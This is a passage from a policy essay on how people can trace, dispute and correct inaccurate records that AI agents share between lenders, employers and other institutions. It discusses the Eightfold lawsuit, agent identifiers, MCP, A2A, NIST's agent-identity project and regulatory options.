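The applicants would have had more support from regulators in 2024. The CFPB's *Background Dossiers and Algorithmic Scores for Hiring, Promotion, and Other Employment Decisions* (2024) told employers that the Act often covers scores they obtain from third parties. It said a developer that drew on public sources or on data from other employers could be "assembling" or "evaluating" information. It also acknowledged that not every company that handles such data is a consumer reporting agency.

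The Trump administration withdrew this guidance in May 2025, according to FindLaw. The withdrawal did not change the Act, so the applicants can still make the same argument, but they can no longer cite the guidance as the regulator's current view.

The case is now in a federal court in California, which has to follow the Zabriskie ruling. The applicants can try to distinguish it because Fannie Mae used its software to help decide which loans to buy, whereas Eightfold allegedly sells the assessments themselves. In *McCalmont v Fed Natl Mortg Assn* (2017), the Ninth Circuit let a similar claim against Fannie Mae survive a motion to dismiss, but that decision isn't binding precedent and came before Zabriskie. On 1 October, *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) described the Eightfold case as an open test and reported no ruling.

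A win for Kistler would give applicants a way to see and dispute their reports, but disputing a score could still be hard. If Eightfold listed a job she never held, Kistler could prove the error, but no document shows that her "likelihood of success" should be 4 instead of 2. If Eightfold wins, a company might avoid the Act by licensing its agents to lenders instead of selling reports to them, even if applicants fare the same.

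### What agent identifiers and protocols can do

Whatever the law requires, a person with a wrong record has to be able to find its source, dispute it and have the correction reach everyone who relied on it. Developers have so far designed AI agent infrastructure mainly for other purposes, such as security and getting agents to work together.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent identifier as a unique label for one running copy of an agent, with its own user, memory and tools. The identifier could also link the agent to the person or company responsible for it and to any sub-agents it created. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) describes an agent that malfunctions across many services. One service can block the agent from its own site, but the agent can still move on to others. With a shared identifier, each service can flag the problem for the rest.

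Elizabeth could use an identifier to find out which agent wrote the entry about her, but not which of its thousands of entries is wrong or what evidence it used. Chan and colleagues suggest that, for privacy, only authorised parties might learn who is behind an agent, so even that information might be closed to her. They leave open who should be authorised. The person a record describes should be able to learn at least the deployer's name.

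Two protocols already help agents exchange information. One, the Model Context Protocol, which the AI company Anthropic released in 2024, gives agents a standard way to use outside tools and databases. It uses OAuth to control access. An OAuth access token can show that an agent had permission to read Elizabeth's file, but not that it understood the file correctly. Chan and colleagues add that such tokens apply to one service at a time, so they can't link an agent's activity across several institutions.

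Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) carries messages between agents, including agents run by different organisations. An agent publishes a description of its skills and how to reach it, and other agents can send it tasks. The lender's agent could use A2A to ask the bank's agent about the March payment, or to send a correction. But neither protocol was designed to let people dispute messages about them.

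Chan and colleagues come closer with two proposals. One is an incident-reporting system that would collect reports of harm from people and agents, filter out spurious ones and help someone respond. This matters between institutions because a company usually can't see how its agent's messages affect other agents. When they wrote, no system for reporting AI incidents committed a government or an industry to respond. If nobody answered Elizabeth's report, she would get less than a credit bureau is required to give her.

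The other proposal is a rollback, which cancels or reverses an agent's action. A rollback could remove an entry from the shared store, but it could not undo every decision based on that entry. Chan and colleagues also warn that easy rollbacks could make developers and users less careful, because somebody else would pay to fix their mistakes.

NIST's work could make records easier to trace. Booth and colleagues want to link an agent's actions to its identity and track the sources of the data it uses. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the aim is to trace an action to the agent and then to the human authority that gave it permission. But the project would start with agents inside organisations and leave out external agents from untrusted sources. It also gives outsiders no way to dispute a record.

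*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the draft received more than 600 formal responses and that NIST was still discussing its next steps in November 2026.

| Infrastructure | Could Elizabeth find the source? | Could she lodge a dispute? | Would a correction travel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identifiers | The agent, if she may see its identifier | No | No, but they could help direct notices |
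| Model Context Protocol | Only if an institution shows her its logs | No | An agent may see it on its next lookup |
| A2A | Only if an institution shows her the messages | No | Yes, if both sides support corrections |
| Proposed incident reports and rollbacks | Possibly, with agent identifiers | Yes, but nobody has to answer | Only where someone can reverse the action |
| NIST's proposed project | Only through an organisation's logs | Not covered | Not covered |

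Much of the missing system would be simple to build. If each entry in the shared store recorded its source and dispute status, existing protocols could carry Elizabeth's dispute to the lender, the lender's questions to her bank, and the correction to everyone whose agent read the entry. But the institutions would have to agree on what the messages mean, and somebody would need a duty to answer them.

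### Mandatory rules, industry standards or waiting

The main reason to make such a duty mandatory is that a shared store can ignore Elizabeth's disputes without losing business, as long as lenders are satisfied. A dispute system also works badly if some institutions don't take part, because their copies keep the error.

But the cost of handling disputes would fall most heavily on small firms. If a dispute office costs $200,000 a year, a lender with a million applicants a year pays 20 cents for each, while one with 5,000 pays $40. Small lenders could share an office, or the law could exempt them from some duties, though their applicants would then have less protection.

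A law also achieves little if nobody enforces it. Since July 2023, New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools and notice to candidates. A state audit in December 2025 found the city's enforcement ineffective, partly because complaints went to the wrong place, and the city issued its first real fines only in 2026, according to Mills.

Industry standards can be more practical because the engineers who run the systems write them. Credit reporting's Metro 2 format is a good precedent. But the bureaus also own the dispute system, which has no space for a bank to explain what it checked. Companies tend to write standards that solve their own problems, and the people described in the records have no say unless someone includes them.

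Voluntary certificates can mislead people. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that the sites it certified were less trustworthy than those it did not. Large companies may also prefer incompatible systems that keep customers from leaving.

The case for waiting is that nobody knows how often agents pass wrong records between real institutions. The technology is also changing quickly, so a detailed rule written now could require a format that is obsolete in two years. The Eightfold case may also show that existing law covers more than companies assume. Polenberg would leave any expansion to legislatures, which can write rules for modern systems instead of extending an old statute to cover them.

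Waiting is also risky, because a bad design is hard to replace once everyone depends on it. Chan and colleagues cite the protocol that directs traffic between internet networks, which lets any network claim to have a route to another. In 2008, a Pakistani internet provider that was trying to block YouTube at home accidentally took it down worldwide. Networks have been slow to adopt a more secure version of the protocol. Reform was also slow in credit reporting, where Congress regulated the bureaus in 1970 but did not impose duties on furnishers until 1996.

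The law should require a few results now and leave the technical details open. When institutions share records for decisions about credit, housing, jobs, insurance or public benefits, people should have the right to see those records and dispute them with someone who has to answer. Institutions should also have to pass on corrections.

Industry groups could choose the message formats, with representatives of the people the records describe taking part. Legislators could wait for better evidence before setting detailed technical rules or much heavier penalties. To get that evidence, they should require institutions to count the disputes they receive and to let independent reviewers check a random sample of their responses.
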